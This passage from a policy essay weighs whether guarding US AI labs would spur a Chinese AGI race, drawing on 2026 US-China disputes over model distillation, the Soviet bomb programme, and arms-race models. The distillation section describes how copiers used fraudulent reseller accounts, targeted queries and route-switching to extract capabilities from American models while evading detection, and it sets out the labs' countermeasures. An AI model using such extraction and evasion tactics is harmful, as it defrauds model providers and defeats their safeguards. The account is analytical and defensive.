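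The new five-year plan extends that freedom. According to Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it gives leading companies more say over which technical routes to follow in state-funded projects. A company that believes in AGI could therefore pursue it partly at public expense, although no leader has made it a national goal. China already has an independent drive towards AGI, but only at a few companies, which have far less computing power than their American competitors. The race described in the spiral argument would require the state to give those companies much more computing power.

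The armed forces want AI for their own purposes. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. Much of this is wide use of AI within the military, for example to guide drones, and would continue even if nobody believed in superintelligence. But a published plan would not mention a secret AGI project, so public documents are poor evidence about the military's aims.

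In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the clearest statement of rivalry by a senior Chinese official. He wrote in an article that AI was a new arena of strategic rivalry between the great powers, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by CursDeGuvernare. The dangers he listed ranged from ideological manipulation to cyberattacks. Existing AI can pose these dangers, so he could give this warning without believing that AGI is close. His article is better evidence of how Beijing might interpret American conduct. The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and if a leading American lab went silent, its officers would help explain the silence to China's leaders. Because Chen already sees AI as a contest between great powers, he may be quick to suspect a weapons project.

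### Old goals and a new one

The independent drive D and the reaction R(a) can differ from one goal to the next. For each goal g, whether chips, wide use or AGI, Chinese effort is

E_g = D_g + R_g(a).

The history of chip policy and the AI plans is evidence that D is large for chips and for wide use, but it is almost no evidence about either term for AGI. An advocate who moves from "China has long wanted to lead in AI" to "China will race for superintelligence whatever we do" has changed g partway through the argument.

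Suppose first that the published plans reflect the state's real aims and its D for AGI is close to zero. A crash programme would then need a cause, which might come from inside China, for instance if DeepSeek made a breakthrough that impressed the leadership. The cause might also come from the United States, where heavy guarding of AI labs could contribute in a way that has little to do with fear.

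Chinese advisers can currently dismiss much American talk of AGI as salesmanship. Costigan notes that American lab leaders can gain whether or not they meet their AGI timelines. If the US government put soldiers around a data centre and assigned the National Security Agency to test its defences, the talk would be harder to dismiss, because the government would be spending money and political capital on the belief that AGI was near and would matter for war. Chinese advisers could conclude that the Americans knew something they didn't. AlphaGo had a similar effect in 2016, when a rival's success showed Chinese officials what the technology could do.

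This effect should grow as labs tighten their security further. If a company encrypts its model weights and vets its staff, Chinese labs would recognise that as what any firm with valuable secrets might do. A lab on a military base under government command would be a much stronger signal. But American companies also release their products, so Chinese researchers can judge the models directly, and a startling new model might change minds in Beijing well before lab security did. If China adopted a new goal, that alone would not show that lab security had caused it.

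If Chinese leaders have already decided to pursue superintelligence and are waiting for the chips, the independent-drive argument is much stronger. Hardening US labs could not then cause the spiral account's worst outcome, in which American security measures lead an uncommitted government to start racing, because Beijing would already have chosen to race. Hardening might still affect the pace, and leaving the labs unhardened would probably help China compete.

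Current evidence suggests that the Chinese state is more likely to be pursuing wide use of AI than AGI, though the military's goals and what leaders say in private are uncertain. This is a problem for advocates of the independent-drive argument, because AGI is a minor item in the plans they cite to prove that China has its own reasons for pursuing AI. The better those plans are as evidence of China's goals, the less they support the claim that nothing could make Beijing start a race.

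### Evidence that would tell them apart

The annual work report covers what the government means to do within the year. If AGI moved from the five-year plan into that report with a date or a budget, it would have become a working goal. The five-year plan also calls for an early start on a set of national science projects for 2035. An AGI project among them would be an even clearer sign that AGI had become a working goal, particularly if the project had its own computing cluster.

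China's allocation of computing power would be harder to disguise than the wording of a plan. A state that wanted wide use would rent computing power to many users, while one that wanted AGI would reserve very large clusters for one or two labs, even if other companies went short. Even a secret project might be detectable, because Huawei and its domestic competitors make so few advanced chips that Alibaba or Tencent would complain if a large share were diverted.

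A shift in China's computing market from training models to running them would be weak evidence that China is favoring wide use over AGI, because training for AGI could grow enormously while its share of the market fell. The China Telecom institute expects running models to take up 80% of the market by 2029. A separate estimate, which CursDeGuvernare credits to The New Web, is that AI agents will multiply demand for computing power nearly tenfold a year for the next two or three years. If both forecasts are right, the remaining 20% would still be many times larger than the whole market today.

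Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which makes sense if China's aim is wide use. A government that expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to stop them. Chorzempa points out that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep their models closed, so one company doing so for profit would be weak evidence that Beijing is seeking AGI. An order from Beijing for all the leading labs to close their models would be much stronger evidence, though it could also be meant to prevent copying.

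What any of these signs can prove depends on when it appears. If Beijing reserved a giant cluster for an AGI project next year, while American labs were still fairly open, the project could not be a reaction to tighter security at those labs. If Beijing did so a year after Washington had put the labs under military security, advocates of hardening would think China was carrying out a plan it already had, while their critics would think the arms race they predicted had begun.

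## US defences against copying and theft of AI models in 2026, and China's response

In 2026 American AI companies, with growing help from their government, tried to make their models harder to copy. China's published goals can't show how Beijing would respond to that, so the events of 2026 are the closest thing to a direct test of the independent-drive argument. Beijing protested when US officials accused or punished Chinese companies, but it kept talking to Washington about AI. By the end of November it had taken no publicly known countermeasure over the copying dispute. At least one Chinese developer had fallen behind schedule by then, reportedly in part because copying had become harder.

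### Locks on files and limits on answers

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to copy a file from the company's computers, by hacking or with an insider's help, and only has to succeed once. A copier can distill a model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The lab sells those answers, so it can't withhold them from everyone and can only try to limit how much suspicious customers extract. Even a lab that guarded its weights perfectly could therefore lose some of its lead through distillation.

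Copying a model through distillation also yields less than stealing it would. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, explains that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. But it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

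Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, describes the company's defences. Anthropic does not sell its model, Claude, in China, so Chinese developers went through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average, which a busy ordinary customer could easily send. The company therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill. It has also tightened its checks on the types of account that copiers most often faked, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training other models.

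Like securing model weights, these defences take away something Chinese developers were getting from American labs without permission. The events of 2026 can therefore help show whether China puts more effort into AI when copying gets harder. But the labs still release their models, so these events can't show how officials in Beijing would interpret a lab's silence.

### From Anthropic's complaint to the Kimi K3 accusation

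In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The American companies had a commercial interest in the complaint, and Anthropic also supports chip export controls, which it thinks distillation undermines. Anthropic claimed that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved any Chinese model. DeepSeek, whose cheap model had alarmed investors a year earlier, accounted for only about 1% of them, although a few well-chosen requests may be very useful in training.

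The White House took up the complaint in a memo on 23 April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that copying let foreign developers release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promised to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate their defences, but Lawfare was "underwhelmed". Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that the State Department also prepared to warn other governments about distilled Chinese models. Trump still visited Beijing in May.

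The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American technology shares fell. Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3. He alleged that the company had a platform that copied American models and switched between routes to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened to impose sanctions and use the Entity List. Moonshot credited its own changes to the model's design, according to The Indian Express.

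On 27 July China's commerce ministry called the US threats "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. It argued that leading Chinese and American models come out close together, presumably to suggest that Chinese developers had little time to copy (Global Times, *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). But copiers can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

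Chinese officials were milder in private. At meetings with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu that month, they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. This account comes from one American official who spoke to Reuters.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling US AI models. The list repeated DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy and alleged that Moonshot had copied from 18 American models.

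They were more careful about Beijing's role, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes this from government direction. The documents Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation, but to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories. Beijing could want that without running, or even approving, a covert campaign against Anthropic.

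The agencies also suggested that American companies improve detection and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and never find out. Altering answers also goes further than blocking access. A Chinese developer who trained on the altered answers could harm its own model without knowing why, and Beijing might well call that sabotage.

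China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Global Times, it described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. It said that by having security agencies issue the statement, Washington was tying individual companies' interests to national security and using state power to interfere in normal business. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but it also offered talks.

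Beijing's objection to security agencies is relevant to hardening the labs because Aschenbrenner wants the NSA to keep testing their defences. If Beijing resents the NSA's name on an advisory document, it would probably resent NSA staff inside the labs even more. But the agencies also accused six Chinese companies by name, and the ministry would surely have protested against that whoever signed the document.

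Only one of the ministry's complaints was about the labs' own measures to keep Chinese users out. In National Law Review's translation, the ministry accused some American AI companies of putting "broad geographical restrictions" in their user agreements. It did not mention detection systems or account checks. It may have left them out because Beijing doesn't mind them, or because complaining that better safeguards were holding Chinese developers back would have meant admitting that those developers had been copying.

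### Linwei Ding and the October measures

Linwei Ding took secrets from inside Google, so his case is closer to what lab hardening, including strict vetting and monitoring of staff, would aim to prevent. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding, a software engineer at the company, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he founded a Shanghai company called Zhisuan and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

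Ding's sales pitch fits the claim that China's goals came first, since he evidently expected an existing official goal to create a market for what he had taken. Prosecutors pointed out that he stressed China's national policies favouring AI when speaking to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, saying he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power.

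A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, so the case is now weaker evidence of a link to Beijing. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

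On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on the start-up investor MiraclePlus, three of its affiliates and Zhisuan under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies this and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and other companies' tools built on its technology, as MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* explains. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) wrongly describes it as a ban on Chinese companies' AI in general. The department cited data security, chiefly that DeepSeek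 stores user data in China, and the order does not prevent anyone from copying American models.

The homeland security secretary signed the order on 24 July, and it took effect within days, but China's commerce ministry did not protest until 20 October, the day after publication. Officials in Beijing may not have known about the order before then, or they may have known and seen no need to comment. Either way, the protest followed the publicity rather than the measure, so a lab that tightened its security without announcing it might draw no protest.

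| US measure | Effect on copying or theft | Commerce ministry's response |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation against Moonshot and threat of sanctions, July | Possible deterrent | 27 July: "AI hegemony", threat of "all necessary measures" |
| Advisory by three security agencies, 8 September | Advice on blocking distillation | 9 September: conditional threat of countermeasures, offer of talks |
| Sanctions over the Ding case, 19 October | Punishment for a past theft | 20 October: demand to revoke them, unspecified measures |
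| DeepSeek order made public, 19 October | None | 20 October: demand to revoke it, appeal to use the AI dialogue |

In all three statements, the ministry was responding to US officials rather than the labs. Its threats also concerned American action against Chinese companies, and it isn't obvious that a lab blocking fake accounts counts as such action.

### Threats without countermeasures

China had shown in June that it could retaliate quickly. That month, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, which bars them from US defence contracts. China's commerce ministry responded on 22 June by cutting off exports to ten American military-related companies, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026). The finance ministry separately barred government bodies from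 buying the products of 46 American companies, without giving a reason, according to Fortune (2026).

That response took about three weeks at most. No comparable step over copying has come to light for the period up to the end of November, almost twelve weeks after the September advisory and six weeks after the Ding sanctions. Beijing had the means to act. It added 113 parties to just one of its sanctions lists in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to JD Supra's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). It could have punished someone quietly, for instance by delaying an American company's licence application, but that would not work well as a warning to others.

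The difference may simply reflect what was at stake. The Pentagon's list penalised two of China's largest technology companies. The September advisory named Alibaba but imposed no penalty, and the October sanctions hit a small start-up and an investor.

Talks on AI continued throughout. On 24 September, two weeks after threatening countermeasures, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations. The consultations also covered tariff cuts and the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

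In November Bessent said that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the November round took place. The dialogue makes it less likely that the copying dispute had convinced Beijing it was in an all-out race, but a government can negotiate and increase its spending at the same time. Beijing also wanted lower tariffs, which gave it good reason to stay in the talks.

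The dispute hasn't clearly led to new Chinese funding or secrecy either. The planning commission was already drafting its large data-centre programme around mid-2026, before the security agencies published their advisory. The closest to new secrecy is the legal protection for Chinese models that Beijing was considering in July. If Beijing adopts it, American defences will have helped to produce Chinese ones, as in an arms-race spiral. The escalation would be mild, because the law would threaten only people who want to steal Chinese models.

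### Late models at Z.AI and Moonshot

The clearest sign that the defences mattered is a delayed release at Z.AI. On 26 November, Reuters reported that the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One unnamed person said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new US rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

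Unnamed people also say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The forecast concerns chips and would hold even if American labs had no defences against copying.

The claim about GLM-5.5 therefore rests on one anonymous person, who also said that the safeguards were only part of the cause. Large models are often finished late, and companies may find it easier to blame Washington than their own engineers. The claim is still plausible, because American agencies had accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. If Z.AI relied on those models' answers, safeguards that made them harder to get could have delayed its work.

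Suppose the report is right. Chinese goals could then be independent of what American labs do while Chinese progress is not. Let a now stand for how tightly American labs guard their work, and let L(a) be what Chinese developers still manage to take from them. Progress P depends on both effort and leakage:

P = f(E, L), where E = D + R(a) and L = L(a).

The effect on Chinese progress of guarding the labs a little more tightly is then

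dP/da = f_E · R′(a) + f_L · L′(a).

f_E and f_L are the gains in progress from slightly more effort and slightly more leakage, and both are positive. L′(a) is negative because hardening reduces leakage. If the independent-drive argument is right, R′(a) is close to zero, so hardening slows China down. On the spiral account, R′(a) is positive, and if it is large enough, hardening could speed China up. A late GLM-5.5 is evidence about the leakage term, but it provides almost no evidence about R′(a), on which the two accounts disagree.

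Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, described much the same combination to a House committee in April. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026) argues that China hopes to overtake the United States by 2030 but that its "ambitions outstrip its abilities", so it must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. China's commerce ministry says the country's achievements have "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. If the ministry is right, stronger US defences would do little to hurt China or help the United States. The ministry has an obvious interest in making this claim, and American labs have an interest in exaggerating how much their rivals copied.

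Chinese developers reacted to the defences in two ways. The American agencies said that when a lab blocked one route to its models, copiers automatically switched to another, and Anthropic thought their campaigns were becoming more intense and sophisticated. This extra effort went into getting past the defences rather than research. The second response, from Z.AI, looks more like extra research. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. Z.AI is short of chips and would have wanted a more efficient design anyway, so the defences may have had little to do with it.

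### Several measures at once, and a few months to judge them

Nobody can say how much of Beijing's anger was about any one US measure, because several came close together. Within a few months of introducing the defences, Washington also accused Chinese companies of theft, imposed sanctions, removed DeepSeek from government systems and restricted overseas computing. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that in July American regulators voted to bar devices with key hardware from certain Chinese companies, and that in October they were about to vote on banning Chinese labs from testing electronics for the US market.

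This mixture of measures makes China's protests hard to interpret but its lack of retaliation more informative. The accusations and sanctions were more provocative than a lab's account checks, so if all of them together produced no countermeasure in this period, the account checks alone would probably have produced none. However, Beijing was also trying to preserve a trade truce and had just hosted Trump at a regional summit in Shenzhen. It might have responded more harshly to the same measures if relations had been worse.

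The short period is a bigger problem. In three months a government can ban some exports, as China did in June, but it can't change a plan and have the change appear in budgets. The 15th Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026, before the White House had said anything about distillation. Beijing normally publishes its annual budget and work report in March, so the 2027 versions will be the first that officials could have written with the whole dispute in mind. By then officials will also have had to consider the November computing rule, and any budget increase would probably be more a response to losing chips than to having accounts blocked.

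## The Soviet atomic bomb: a rival programme facing laboratory secrecy

The Soviet atomic bomb project is easier to judge than China's response to the American measures of 2026, because it ended with a successful test in 1949 and historians have read many of its records. They can largely separate Moscow's own interest in a bomb from the effects of Western secrecy, Hiroshima and spying. Secrecy made at least one Soviet physicist suspicious, but Stalin kept the project small until the Americans had used the bomb. This supports the claim that guarding a laboratory provokes little extra effort. However, the crash programme began within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, which counts against the broader claim that a rival's effort doesn't depend on American conduct.

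### Soviet fission research before 1942

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, before the Manhattan Project began. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split with no outside trigger. Maslov (1941) urged the military to use atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying on recent papers published mostly abroad. Maslov and his colleagues in Kharkov had also proposed a uranium explosive and centrifuges for separating uranium, according to the Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941).

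On the timing test, the goal came first, but it belonged to scientists rather than the state. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that officials assumed nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. China's position on AGI looks similar, since a few companies are committed to it and the government apparently is not.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. When he got hold of some recent foreign journals, he noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb. He had a personal reason to notice the gap, because his own major discovery of 1940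 had drawn no published response. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, attributes that lack of response to Western caution.

The strength of Flyorov's inference depends on the ratio

P(silence | weapons project) / P(silence | no weapons project).

Physicists had been publishing openly on fission, and then they suddenly stopped. Some of them could have left for other war work, but the silence was much more likely if there was a secret bomb programme than if there wasn't.

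In 1942 Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. According to the spiral account, a Chinese analyst would draw a similar inference if American AI labs stopped publishing. But Flyorov was right, so there was no misunderstanding to correct.

Moscow also had better evidence than missing papers, because Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg write that these reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. According to the Wilson Center, both the scientists and the intelligence reports led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Even Scientific Russia, which celebrates Flyorov's letter, says he was recalled from the front in 1943 after intelligence had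 confirmed the Western project.

Stolen information therefore raised Soviet effort as well as helping Soviet physicists. The earlier equation for effort left this out. If the reaction R depends both on how tightly the labs guard their work (a) and on what leaks out (L), then

E = D + R(a, L), and dE/da = R_a + R_L · L′(a).

R_a is the alarm caused by secrecy itself, and R_L is the alarm caused by what spies bring home. Since L′(a) is negative, hardening could even lower a rival's effort if stolen reports alarm it more than silence does. The reports seem to have mattered more in 1941 and 1942. R_L could have a different sign in another case, because a spy might report that a guarded project was less impressive than it looked.

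### A small programme, 1943–1945

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb effort, was still pleading for more support in a September 1944 letter to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. The Soviet government had known about the Anglo-American project for about three years by then, but neither the secrecy around the project nor the spies' confirmation of its purpose had been enough to start a crash programme.

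The war partly explains the small budget, since the Soviet Union was fighting Germany on its own territory and had little to spare for an uncertain weapon. Soviet leaders may also have doubted their spies. The historian David Holloway, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, thinks espionage would have helped the project more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war. The small budget is therefore only moderate evidence that secrecy failed to alarm Stalin.

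### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The end of the war was freeing people and factories, so the Soviet programme would probably have grown somewhat anyway. But Germany had surrendered in May, and Stalin gave the order in August, which suggests that Hiroshima was the main cause.

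Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and changed what having one was worth to Stalin. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Stalin did not consider nuclear weapons very significant in themselves, but he understood how important they were to the Americans. If so, he wanted a bomb largely for its effect on the United States, no matter how long his physicists had been interested in fission. AlphaGo's public victory in 2016 was a similar but much milder demonstration.

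Washington then relaxed its secrecy, which provides a rough version of the loosening test. On 11 August it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped that a single authorised account would stop tens of thousands of former employees from leaking their own. Soviet engineers used the report as a textbook and a checklist of problems to solve. There is no sign that it reassured Stalin, though few publications could have done so five days after Hiroshima.

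Soviet secrecy left Americans guessing about the bomb programme. Time magazine repeated rumours that Stalin had ordered Lazar Kaganovich, his heavy industry chief, to produce a bomb in two years. It also mentioned a report from Paris that Russia had rays able to explode an atomic bomb from 12 miles away. In fact, someone else was in charge of the project, and the bomb took four years.

### What the spies supplied

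Soviet spies copied about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb, which the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall each supplied. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, enough material in one place to sustain a chain reaction. In the plutonium design, ordinary explosives squeeze a core from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of density,

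m_c ∝ 1/ρ²,

so squeezing the core to twice its density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. Having two sources for the design also helped persuade Moscow that it was not an American trick. The project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

The design also weakened the attempt by Britain and the United States to corner the world's good uranium ore. A simpler bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, requires a rare form of uranium that the Soviets would have struggled to separate from poor ore, but poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws a parallel with AI, where limits on chips and on information may reinforce each other. The Soviets also got around the ore controls by seizing uranium in central Europe around the end of the war, which by their own admission saved them at least a year.

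Holloway says the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so spying saved two or three years. Gordin is less sure that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Holloway's view seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but his dates are an informed guess. Part of the record also comes from wartime spy documents released in 1992 (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*, 1998) by Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had an obvious interest in its predecessors' reputation.

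Even perfect security would therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb rather than prevented it. But a short delay could have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter American intervention. The discovery of the spying also did political damage. The exposure of the British physicist Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chances of international control of nuclear weapons.

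Despite its secrecy, the Manhattan Project was not well guarded against the Soviets. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, it kept its work from the Axis powers and from Congress. Groves was especially worried that Congress would discover the budget and cut it. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. The United States thus gave the Soviets a warning sign by withholding papers, but failed to keep the secrets from them. An AI lab could do the reverse by guarding its weights and methods closely while still publishing research that would be of little use to anyone trying to copy its work.

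### "When we cut, they build"

People who think restraint achieves little often quote Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, who said of Soviet arms spending, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) cite House budget hearings from 1979 for this wording in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. In a separate essay, Trachtenberg cites Brown's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee on 21 February 1979 for almost the same words, so Brown may have used the line twice.

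An officer interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* remembered Brown's remark differently, as "When we cut, they built even more". That version fits the deterrence model, in which weakness encourages a rival, whereas Brown's own words describe an independent drive. Caspar Weinberger, Brown's successor, quoted him to the Senate in January 1981, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, then said that American building was the best way to get the Soviets to stop. But if the Soviets built regardless of what the Americans did, American building would not have stopped them.

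The 1970s provide the best evidence for Brown. Annual US defence spending fell by 35% in real terms between 1969 and 1975 while Soviet spending rose steadily, according to the U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*. The officer in *Engineer Memoirs* recalled that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets went on to 1,600. Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the growth in Soviet weapon numbers came mainly from the needs of the Soviet defence industry. However, Trachtenberg and colleagues work for an institute that has long argued this side. The American cut also came largely from winding down the Vietnam War, so Moscow had no particular reason to respond with cuts of its own.

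The other half of the remark, that the Soviets build when the United States builds, soon came into doubt. Weinberger told Congress that Soviet defence spending had grown by 5% a year for a decade. According to a press report held by the Reagan Library, CIA analysts had come to believe that growth since 1979 was well below that, and some thought it might be zero. Ramsay's *The Soviet ‘threat’* reports that a NATO study reached a similar conclusion about the seven years to 1984. Ramsay sensibly points out that the estimates had changed, and that nobody knew what the Soviets were really spending. Walsh's *Expenditure Debate* adds that comparisons of the two budgets ignored what the Soviets were getting for their money.

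Flat Soviet spending during an American build-up would still fit an independent drive. But there is evidence from particular weapons that Moscow did react. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) finds the action-reaction pattern especially strong around 1970, in missile defence and multiple-warhead missiles. A reaction could also be cheap. Physics Today's *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* reports that Soviet advisers persuaded Mikhail Gorbachev that he could neutralise Star Wars, the American missile shield that helped prompt China's 863 Program, for much less than it would cost to build.

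The most useful account for the Chinese case, Gray's *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), rejects the idea that each American weapon produced a Soviet response. Soviet programmes followed five-year plans and had considerable inertia. But Gray thought large changes in the American defence budget, such as the one during the Korean War, would eventually show up in Soviet budgets. If he was right, comparing the two countries year by year would miss this reaction, and some of the Soviet military growth of the 1970s could have been a delayed response to earlier American spending. China's five-year plans could hide a reaction in the same way.

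Brown was also describing a rivalry to which both sides had committed themselves decades earlier. On AGI, the Chinese state looks more like Stalin's government in 1944, which knew about the technology but had not yet decided to fund it.

### A wartime weapon and products on public sale

The small Soviet response to secrecy may understate how strongly China would react to a similar signal, because the Soviet Union was at war. Stalin had few resources to spare in 1943, while China is at peace and could fund a large AI project much sooner if its leaders became alarmed.

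Other differences point the opposite way. The Soviet state was the only possible customer for a Soviet bomb, so little happened until Stalin wanted one. Chinese AI companies have paying customers and would keep working without a government order. AI also improves in steps, whereas an atomic bomb either explodes or doesn't, so no single AI release is likely to be as decisive as Hiroshima was.

Commercial secrecy also makes silence harder to interpret. A Chinese researcher who noticed missing papers, as Flyorov did, could attribute their absence to companies protecting their business. The denominator in the ratio above is therefore much larger than it was in 1942, and the ratio is closer to one.

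Chinese developers can also test a new American model within days of its release, whereas Soviet physicists had no American bomb to examine. If demonstrations drive effort more than secrecy does, as in 1945, then releases probably spur China on more than lab security does. This would change if a lab both tightened its security and kept its strongest models to itself. Beijing's only evidence would then be the lab's silence, possibly for years, until the United States used the system conspicuously.

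## From a strong drive to a policy: does hardening cost little and restraint gain little?

A state can have strong reasons of its own to build something and still build more of it when a rival does. The history of Chinese chip policy and the 2017 AI plan is mostly evidence about China's own reasons. Whether a harder US line does little harm depends on how much more China would do in response, while the gains from restraint depend on the kind of restraint Washington offers. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations help separate these questions.

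### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his model of two rival countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Let x be Chinese effort and y American effort, so that dx/dt is the rate at which Chinese effort grows. The term ky is China's reaction to American effort. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as measures of mutual fear. The term −ax slows that growth. Richardson thought of it as fatigue, because heavy spending exhausts a country, though Smith points out that it could equally stand for bureaucratic inertia. The constant g is what China would add even if the United States did nothing. Richardson called it grievance, and it corresponds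 to the independent drive. In the American equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

Effort stops changing when both rates are zero, which gives x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Putting the second expression into the first and solving for x gives the level at which Chinese effort settles:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

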